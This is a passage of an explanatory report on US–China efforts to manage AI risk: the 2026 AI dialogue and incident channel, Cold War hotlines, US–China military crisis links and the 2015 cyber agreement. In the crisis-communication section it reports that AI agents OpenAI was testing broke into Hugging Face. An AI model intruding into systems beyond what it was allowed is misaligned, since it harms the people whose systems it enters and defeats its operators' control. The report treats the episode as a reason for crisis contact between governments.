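# US–China protocols on AI misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication

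## What the two governments are trying to agree on

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping set up talks between their governments on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue. The two sides also agreed in principle on an incident channel, a direct line on which either government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both decisions in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and gave November as the date of the next round. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that this round took place, and the public record contains no text that binds either government.

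Most of what outsiders know about the purpose of the talks comes from American officials' speeches. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech. Chinese officials have said less, and researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that their government had yet to set out a clear public agenda and that this left the Americans to write much of it.

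### Three parts

An agreement covering everything that officials and experts have raised would have three parts: practices against AI misuse, restraint and clarity about cyberattacks, and a way to communicate in a crisis. The governments do not divide the subject this way, but the division is useful because the parts are at very different stages, and work on cyberattacks has hardly begun.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, whether by a criminal, a terrorist or a state. American officials have mostly talked about non-state actors, which are people or groups acting without a government's authority. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*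 (2026). US officials published no text of the protocol when they announced it. Days later China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a lesser commitment than a protocol.

One such practice is testing before release. A company developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can have testers try to get useful help from it with making a biological weapon. If they succeed, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. American and Chinese developers could compare how they run such tests without handing each other the models. Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that both might want to do this because a model that makes a terrorist's work easier is dangerous to both countries, whether it was developed in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

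Cyberattacks are harder to agree on because both governments run hacking operations. *Restraint* would mean promising not to hack certain targets. *Clarity* would mean each government telling the other in advance which operations it would treat as preparation for war. Nuclear command and control is the obvious candidate for such an agreement. It consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders detect attacks and order or withhold nuclear use. Washington and Beijing could each promise to keep their hackers, and any AI system working for them, out of the other's nuclear command and control. Neither has publicly done so in these talks, but a Chinese expert whose proposals appeared in the newsletter AI Safety in China wants the dialogue to cover cyberattacks, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command.

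The closest the two governments have come to a shared rule in this area is a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, says the agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy". The agreement does not cover breaking into computer networks. The sentences announcing the dialogue and the channel in September, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refer to "risks and benefits" and "incidents" but do not mention cyberattacks either.

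Crisis communication is the most advanced of the three. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Tsinghua researchers cite the episode as a reason for steady contact between the two capitals. If the agents had broken into a hospital network in Shanghai instead, defenders there would have seen a skilled intrusion coming from American machines, with no way of knowing that nobody in Washington had ordered it. A message within the hour, admitting the accident and identifying the machines, would have given Beijing a reason not to retaliate.

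The incident channel is separate from the communication lines between the two armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry said the governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the ministry's statement as light on details.

### The ladder from talks to arms control

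Rival governments can deal with a dangerous technology at several levels of commitment, and each level asks more of them than the one below.

1. *Talks.* Officials exchange views and go home with no new obligations.
2. *Confidence-building measures.* Each side volunteers a step, such as advance notice of a missile test, that makes its conduct easier to read. Nobody gives up a weapon.
3. *Arms control.* The sides accept limits on what they may build or deploy, normally with verification, so that each can check that the other complies.

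The first official US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, attributes this to whom each side sent. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, mainly the limits on selling or renting out advanced AI chips.

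In a Track 2 dialogue, the participants are experts without official roles, whose ideas may inform governments. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said at a Brookings (2025) event that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and security since October 2019. Such groups can do slow work that ministers have no time for. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* lists clarifying terminology as a subject of US–Chinese expert discussions, alongside loss of control and AI-enabled cyber threats. Two governments that mean different things by "incident" will not get much use out of an incident channel. Track 2 participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Edelman, a participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" and that the governments do not trust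 each other on these issues.

Arms control, the most ambitious kind of agreement, is in poor shape even where it has the longest history. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A return to treaties of that type is unlikely in a world of three nuclear "peers", according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper finds more room for agreements on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons.

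*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, argues that the current talks are an exercise in confidence-building and should be judged as one. Confidence-building measures have a more modest aim than arms control. They are meant to reduce opacity between rivals and so lower the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that nobody intended. Lonergan reasons that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they would not restrain AI development in either country or shift the balance of AI power between the two, and they come with no enforcement or verification. In her view, it therefore makes little sense to fault them for failing to limit anything.

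She also explains why the two governments might settle for a confidence-building measure. Both treat AI as a race (Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins"), and both worry about how AI could affect decisions on nuclear weapons. Such a measure lets them act on that worry while they continue to compete.

Lonergan's classification matches what the two governments intend, but it overstates what they have built, because a line reduces opacity only once it is in use. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. On the public evidence, the two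 governments are still at the stage of talks, though they have said they intend to move to the next.

Some analysts want the two governments to aim higher, but verification is the standing obstacle. In early 1963, the main dispute between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests was how many inspections a year each would allow on its soil (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never settled it, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the ones that called for inspectors. AI is harder to inspect than a test site because an explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy in secret.

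Political will is also missing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Carnegie analysts reject any "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and they call a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Singer agrees that full treaties are premature, since the two countries cannot yet agree on which risks are the most serious. But he also warns that a modest deal, confined to what both can accept today, could lock them into rules that the technology soon makes obsolete.

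Confidence-building may also fail because one side misreads a signal meant to reassure it. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organise with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise proves little about how real leaders would behave, but it suggests that the two sides need to agree on what signals mean before they have to use them. This supports holding regular talks as well as having a hotline.

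### Why the parts need different things

Companies build the models, so each government would carry out a protocol against misuse mainly through domestic rules that get its own companies to test models, screen customers and guard the model files against theft. This doesn't take much trust between the governments, because a Chinese developer that turns away a terrorist protects Americans too, even when relations are poor. The governments still have a reason to coordinate, because a terrorist refused by one country's companies can try the other's.

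Open-weight models upset this arrangement because their makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and can then neither withdraw the models nor control their use. The maker of a closed model can keep it from non-state actors through security and customer checks, but the maker of an open-weight model can do so only before publication. Bessent's phrase, taken literally, would therefore place a heavy burden on developers who publish their models, and the Chinese expert in the AI Safety in China newsletter is already wary of that. She warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI and open-source models as security threats, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment rules that Washington alone had defined. So the two governments would need to do some of the drafting together, even for rules that each enforces at home.

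Restraint in cyberspace asks for something else, because the promise binds the governments themselves, including their militaries and intelligence services. Two features of hacking make such a promise hard to trust. One is attribution, the work of finding out who carried out a cyberattack and whether a government ordered it. It can be slow, and its results are easy to dispute. A government could break its word and deny it, or keep its word and take the blame for a criminal gang. The other is pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a rival's networks in peacetime so as to disrupt them later. An intruder who wants to read the files of a power company and an intruder who wants to be able to switch it off may look the same to the company's defenders until the lights go out. A government that wanted to prove it had stopped would have to reveal where its hackers had been, and that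 would cost it the access and the methods together. (How such an intrusion could turn into a wider conflict is a subject of its own.)

A channel needs far less, only a sender and a receiver who answers. The difficulty has been getting an answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two countries had created for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, suggests that calls on an AI line could also go unanswered. It also notes that China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

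Two proposals try to work around this. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren studied US–China mechanisms that have lasted, including a consultative agreement between the two militaries on safety at sea. They found that such mechanisms survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends placing the line in civilian agencies, arguing that political shocks disrupt military contacts more easily. It also recommends using other mechanisms to handle clearly hostile attacks by a state.

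That last rule would protect the channel from the worst disputes, but it depends on officials already knowing what kind of incident they are facing. A warning would help most in the hours before anyone knows who was behind an attack, so officials would have to start talking before they could tell whether the incident belonged on the channel.

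## Hotlines and military contacts before AI, 1963 to 2023

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, in which each leader had waited hours for the other's letters. The United States had found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, and President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain over them through embassies, telegrams and radio broadcasts. On 26 October a messenger delivered a letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy's translation, the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the whole message, and a second one with tougher terms arrived before Kennedy had answered. The *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's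 Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) says that on 28 October Kennedy replied to a Soviet broadcast because the official text had still not reached him.

### A text link between two capitals

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a hotline between the two capitals to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed both governments why they needed one. According to the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, the United States renewed its proposal on 12 December 1962, Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, and the hotline began operating on 30 August.

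The hotline created by the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) was a set of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by telegraph, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the other with machines to print it. According to Simon and Simon, the negotiators preferred text because they feared that a phone call would invite outbursts and mistranslations, and because a typed message would give leaders time to think before they answered.

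The 1963 memorandum required little of the two governments beyond keeping their ends of the line running continuously and delivering incoming messages promptly to their heads of government. It did not list the occasions for using the line, and American negotiators had argued that there was no need to specify them all in advance. The two sides did not agree on one until 1971, when they committed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear incident that could raise the risk of war. The AI incident channel is therefore not unusual in starting without published thresholds, though eight years would be a long time to wait for them.

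Leaders first used the hotline in earnest in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he and President Lyndon Johnson had sent each other 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June.

The exchange on 8 June came closest to what the hotline's designers had in mind. Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean, and Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline before Kosygin had heard of it from anyone else. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. According to an official American history printed with the memorandum, Washington also used the line in that war to keep Moscow from misreading US fleet movements.

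Johnson also got results when he complained to Kosygin that Soviet newspapers were repeating an Egyptian charge that American planes had joined the fighting. He wrote that Kosygin knew perfectly well where the American carriers were. Moscow then asked the crews of its ships in the area, who had seen no American planes take part, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats spent days rebutting a story that Moscow had already checked.

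On 10 June Kosygin used the same machine to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Six messages followed in little more than three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and reported that Israel was about to stop fighting. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to level-headed American officials and consider the hotline a poor place to negotiate. The hotline was also faster than the diplomats. On 6 June a reply from Johnson reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors had begun a meeting at the United Nations, and the American ambassador had to relay its contents to his Soviet colleague.

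The next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, led to both a quick reassurance and a nuclear alert. On 23 October, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to accuse Israel of breaking a ceasefire. According to the archive's notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), his message arrived at 12:36 p.m. and President Richard Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m. Nixon promised to insist that Israel respect the ceasefire.

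The following night Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together. His *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) added that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The message seems to have come through the Soviet ambassador, not the hotline. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its nuclear forces, and Nixon later recalled that "words were not making our point". He did use the hotline on 27 October. His *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* quoted the threat back to Brezhnev and said Washington had taken these "serious words" seriously. The two leaders had frightened each other badly despite being in almost hourly contact.

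### Rules for ships that met every day

The hotline was for leaders in an emergency, but American and Soviet warships met often. In the late 1960s some of them collided, and aircraft flew threateningly close. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which gave commanders rules for these encounters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it required ships to avoid collisions and stay out of the other navy's formations, and surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance. It also prohibited simulating attacks, shining lights on the other side's bridges and performing aerobatics over its ships.

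Ships manoeuvring close together would use accepted international signals so that their captains could tell each other directly what they intended to do. Each navy would give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers each navy posted to its country's embassy in the other capital. They also met once a year to review the incidents. After the first meeting, they extended the ban on simulated attacks to each other's non-military ships.

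Naval officers negotiated the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. Smith says in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they needed only two nine-day sessions because they avoided political attention. They also kept the yearly reviews quiet. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the American navy had a stamp for the papers that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one review in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the man would be punished, which he probably would not have said in front of reporters.

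The reviews continued while the governments had suspended all their other military contacts. In 1985 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed one for six months over the killing of a US officer in East Germany, after which the navies met as usual. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records a review with the Russian navy in July of that year, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

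Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though his own department ran the agreement he was judging. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but not all of it, because relations had been bad for years by 1985.

### The lines to Beijing

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which borrowed much from the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Officers from the two sides would meet privately every year to discuss safety at sea. The American delegation avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War. The new agreement left out the earlier one's signalling system, and the two navies did not commit to a common set of signals until 2014, when they did so with other Pacific navies. The defence ministers signed rules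 of behaviour for encounters at sea later that year and added rules for aircraft in 2015.

The presidents also got a secure telephone link in 1998. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), it was announced in April, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright hoped leaders would use it to talk "rapidly, directly and candidly". A year later, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Bill Clinton's call.

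In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3, a US Navy surveillance plane, over the South China Sea. The American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and the US government urgently wanted to know what had happened to them. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn't the Answer*, report that the leaders did not use the presidential line and that China answered no calls for 24 hours. Freeman and McFarland write that the American ambassador waited 12 hours for the Foreign Ministry. An embassy official remembered "the day of phone calls not returned". Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, writes that the two governments eventually settled the matter at the top, without help from working-level channels.

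The Pentagon spent years asking for its own line, and in February 2008 China agreed to the Defense Telephone Link. Either capital can request an encrypted call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although the two sides can agree to talk at once. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) quotes David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link. He said Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and "nothing would happen".

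The two militaries have sometimes managed to talk during a crisis. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled that when the Americans called, "It just rang." About a day later, military officials did talk, and Haenle, who then worked on China at the White House, says that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. He also points out that incidents officers settle quietly never make the news, so a list of famous crises makes the channels look worse than they are.

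The Defense Telephone Link had its clearest success in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election. Retired officers and other experts in Track 2 talks told the Pentagon about this fear, so General Mark Milley, the top American officer, knew to address it when he used the link. He assured his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

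After Pelosi visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, in August 2022, China cut three regular military contacts with the United States: talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. These were meant to head off trouble before it became urgent. Milley and Defense Secretary Austin also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts during the visit. In November, Biden met Xi, and the two governments announced that they would resume some of the dialogues that China had shut down.

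Three months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Within hours, Austin requested a call with Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, who declined. Washington believed the link existed for exactly this kind of event. Wei's ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a talk and had violated international norms by shooting the balloon down. Washington had also cut a contact that week by cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing.

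Biden and Xi met again near San Francisco in November 2023, and Xi agreed to reopen the military channels. The Chinese Defence Ministry confirmed the commitment on 30 November. The U.S. Naval Institute article urged the two sides to use the occasion to find ways to keep the channels open when tension rose.

### Why the calls went unanswered

American officials see a crisis channel as a safety measure. They expect ships and aircraft to come close to each other and accidents to happen, so they want a way to explain an accident before anyone retaliates. After the balloon episode, Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the difficulty of reaching Chinese officers was "really dangerous". He accused Beijing of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington.

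Many Chinese writers think American commanders will fly and sail closer to China if they can count on a phone call to smooth over a collision. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view as "seatbelts for speeders". A Chinese defence spokesman made a similar point in 2021, when he objected to Washington asking for a hotline while it built up its forces in the region. Haenle interviewed Chinese security experts that year and found that some saw talks about safe operations as an endorsement of the operations themselves. Others valued uncertainty because it helped to deter the Americans. But Chinese opinion is divided. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defence University, wanted high-level military exchanges to resume, and another scholar called the existing measures "rudimentary" compared with those of the Cold War.

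Some Chinese scholars also point to the difference in power between China and the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could safely be open because they were roughly equal, while China is militarily weaker than the United States and has more to lose from openness. This argument was reasonable for most of the period, but it weakens as China's forces grow.

Morris and Marcrum say that Beijing uses hotlines to manipulate crises. They quote a 2020 Chinese military text that advises officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". On its own this is weak evidence, since any army might tell its officers the same. Another passage they quote is more troubling because it recommends military coercion and, if that fails, a small battle to stop a larger war. An officer who followed that advice might not want to calm the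 other side.

The other explanation is that Chinese officers cannot answer. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, the military reports to the Communist Party, and nobody will pick up the phone without the Party's authorisation. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which information flows downwards and lower officials have little power to decide. An official who talked to a foreign government on his own initiative could face charges of foreign influence, so officials wait for the top leaders to settle on a response, which may take days.

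Each explanation probably fits different calls. In 2001 and 2009 Chinese officials were silent at first and then talked, which suggests they were slow to decide. In 2023 they gave a reason for refusing, so giving the staff on the line more authority would not have helped. In 2020 Chinese officials wanted to hear from Milley because they thought the United States might attack soon. Beijing seems more likely to take a call about a danger it fears than one in which Washington explains something it has just done.

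### What the working channels had in common

A centralised government could still reply quickly. Simon and Simon think that the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet system, drafted most or all of Kosygin's messages together during the 1967 war. It could do so quickly because its members, who had the authority to reply, were in session throughout the war. The memorandum also obliged both governments to deliver messages to their leaders without delay. By contrast, the Defense Telephone Link gave the receiving side at least two days to respond, and its staff could only promise to ask their superiors.

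At sea, a Soviet captain who signalled to an American ship was following rules his government had already approved, and an attaché who received a complaint knew which office to send it to. Because of the annual reviews, the officers concerned had met before the next collision and had practice discussing embarrassing facts. This history fits well with Godek and Elmgren's finding that regular meetings and a narrow scope help a channel last.

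Routine did not protect the Chinese version from politics. The U.S. Naval Institute article attributes this to the level at which the agreements were signed. Warner and Gorshkov, the navy chiefs who signed the 1972 agreement, acted for their heads of government, while the Chinese agreements bind only the defence ministry, which the Party leadership can order to break off contact. A higher-level signature would probably help, but it cannot be enough, because the 1998 telephone link connected the presidents themselves and was not used during the EP-3 crisis. The level of signature could also become an issue for the military crisis-communications memorandum promised in September 2026.

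Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpartisan American coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay in post when presidents changed so that Chinese leaders had a familiar person to talk to. They also take up a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text line on which staff could acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior Chinese officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived while his superiors decided what to say. This might have reduced the delay in the first hours of the EP-3 crisis, but it would not have helped Austin in 2023, since Beijing had received his request and turned it down.

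## The 2015 cyber agreement and what became of it

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. That promise is the nearest precedent for a US–China pledge on AI-run cyberattacks. An earlier working group of officials, set up to deal with the problem, had lasted ten months.

### The working group of 2013

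Secretary of State John Kerry announced the group in April 2013 while visiting China, and senior civilian and military officials from both sides first met in Washington on 8 July. The main American complaint was the theft of intellectual property from US companies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). In February a private security firm had traced years of such theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. China denied it, but James Lewis, a former US official, told Congress in July that "in private, they aren't disavowing it anymore".

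There had been some progress at a UN meeting in June, when China dropped its objection to the view that existing international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. But Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had begun leaking documents about American hacking and surveillance, which made it awkward for Washington to criticize others.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking American companies. These were its first charges against hackers who worked for a state, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*. Within a day, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charges fabricated, denied that the Chinese military had ever stolen trade secrets and announced the suspension of the working group, according to the ministry's *China Reacts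 Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). Kerry tried to revive the group in Beijing in July but failed, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry’s Beijing trip* (2014). Beijing had responded to an American act it disliked by closing a channel that dealt with the same problem, as it did again when it cut military contacts in 2022.

### What Obama and Xi promised

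The threat of sanctions brought the two sides back together. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious hacking, and by August newspapers were reporting that he would soon use it against Chinese people and companies. He called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have spoiled Xi's visit. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, a top Communist Party official, to negotiate.

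The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), issued on 25 September, contains the terms:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.
- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Within the limits of its own laws, it would investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and act against attacks coming from its territory.
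- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side was answering these requests. A hotline would let officials pass disputes about the requests to their superiors.

The hotline was therefore meant for complaints arising from police work, not for warning the other government of an attack in progress. A separate document covered crisis communication between the two militaries, as in the 2026 arrangements. In December 2015 the two sides agreed on guidelines for requests and planned joint exercises, but they still had to define procedures for the hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Chinese agencies in the dialogue included the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service that American prosecutors would link to commercial hacking three years later.

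The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, meaning the theft of another government's political and military secrets. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) says both leaders tacitly accepted that such espionage would continue. The bilateral terms also did not mention pre-positioning.

Even the ban on commercial theft depended on motive, and neither leader explained how to tell commercial hacking from hacking for national security. Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, so a Chinese official who ordered the theft of an aircraft design could sincerely regard it as defence work. The word "knowingly" weakened the ban further, since a government could claim it did not know what its contractors were doing.

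The wording spread quickly all the same. Britain made a similar deal with China the following month, and in November the G20 leaders adopted nearly the same sentence. Burke doubts the G20 would have done so without the US–China agreement.

### Did China comply?

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests, over almost three and a half years from early 2013. The data came from breaches that FireEye had investigated for clients, client networks that it monitored and its own detection products. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 in 25 other countries.

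FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but from September 2015 to June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years, and the security executives and government advisers Reuters spoke to thought China was keeping its word.

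But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reports a similar decline in economic espionage, from more than 60 operations in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement and a handful afterwards. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the decline came before the agreement.

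FireEye's data covered only its own customers and would have missed a group that kept working but learned to hide. The intrusions it detected after the agreement were also hard to classify. At one American technology company, hackers who had been in the network since August 2015 were collecting data on navigation software. FireEye wrote that such technology could serve military, security or economic ends, and that it could not tell which without knowing who later used it. Counting intrusions therefore gave outsiders no direct way to tell whether China was breaking the agreement.

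### Why the hacking fell and came back

The sanctions threat explains why China signed and probably why hacking dipped before the visit. It cannot explain a decline that started in mid-2014, because Obama did not sign the sanctions order until April 2015. The indictment of the five officers fits the timing much better. It came a month after FireEye's count of more than 70 and showed that American investigators could identify individual Chinese officers.

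Changes inside the Chinese military may have mattered just as much. The Strategist, an Australian journal of security commentary, suggests that some PLA units had been hacking companies on the side for private gain, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign stopped this. At the end of 2015 Xi moved most military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force to prepare for war, and the Ministry of State Security took over much of the espionage. The new force came too late to have started the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign was under way by 2013.

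A third possibility is that Chinese hackers got better at hiding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, John Carlin, then a senior Justice Department official, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Some hackers may also have changed targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

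FireEye credited Xi's reforms, American pressure and public exposure of the hacking. That exposure included a 2013 report that FireEye counts as its own, so it was partly crediting its own work. The explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that the promise required little of Beijing. It gave up a conspicuous kind of hacking that it was already reducing, and in return Xi got a state visit without sanctions. Segal and Laskai consider a harsher reading, that Beijing always meant to continue and "just intended to stop getting caught".

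The promise survived the change of president for a while, and the two governments reaffirmed it in October 2017. As late as July 2018, Lewis said in an interview (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*) that "most people think it's holding", though he warned that the trade war could break it. By then American trade officials had concluded that the theft was continuing. The Strategist called their evidence for the years after 2015 "rather limited", because most of the cases were older.

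Their case was stronger by November. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) cited security companies that had seen inactive Chinese groups resume work, using generic tools that made attribution harder. The office was defending tariffs it had already imposed, so it had an interest in finding a breach. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was more measured that month. According to Reuters, he said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

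On 20 December 2018, the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. Announcing the charges, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). To show motive, he said many of the victims worked in industries that a Chinese government plan had singled out for growth. That is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the agreement had no procedure for deciding whether it was enough.

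Segal and Laskai think worsening relations may also have led the hackers to return. Washington was restricting Chinese investment and imposing tariffs by 2018, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping its promise.

### The UN norms on critical infrastructure

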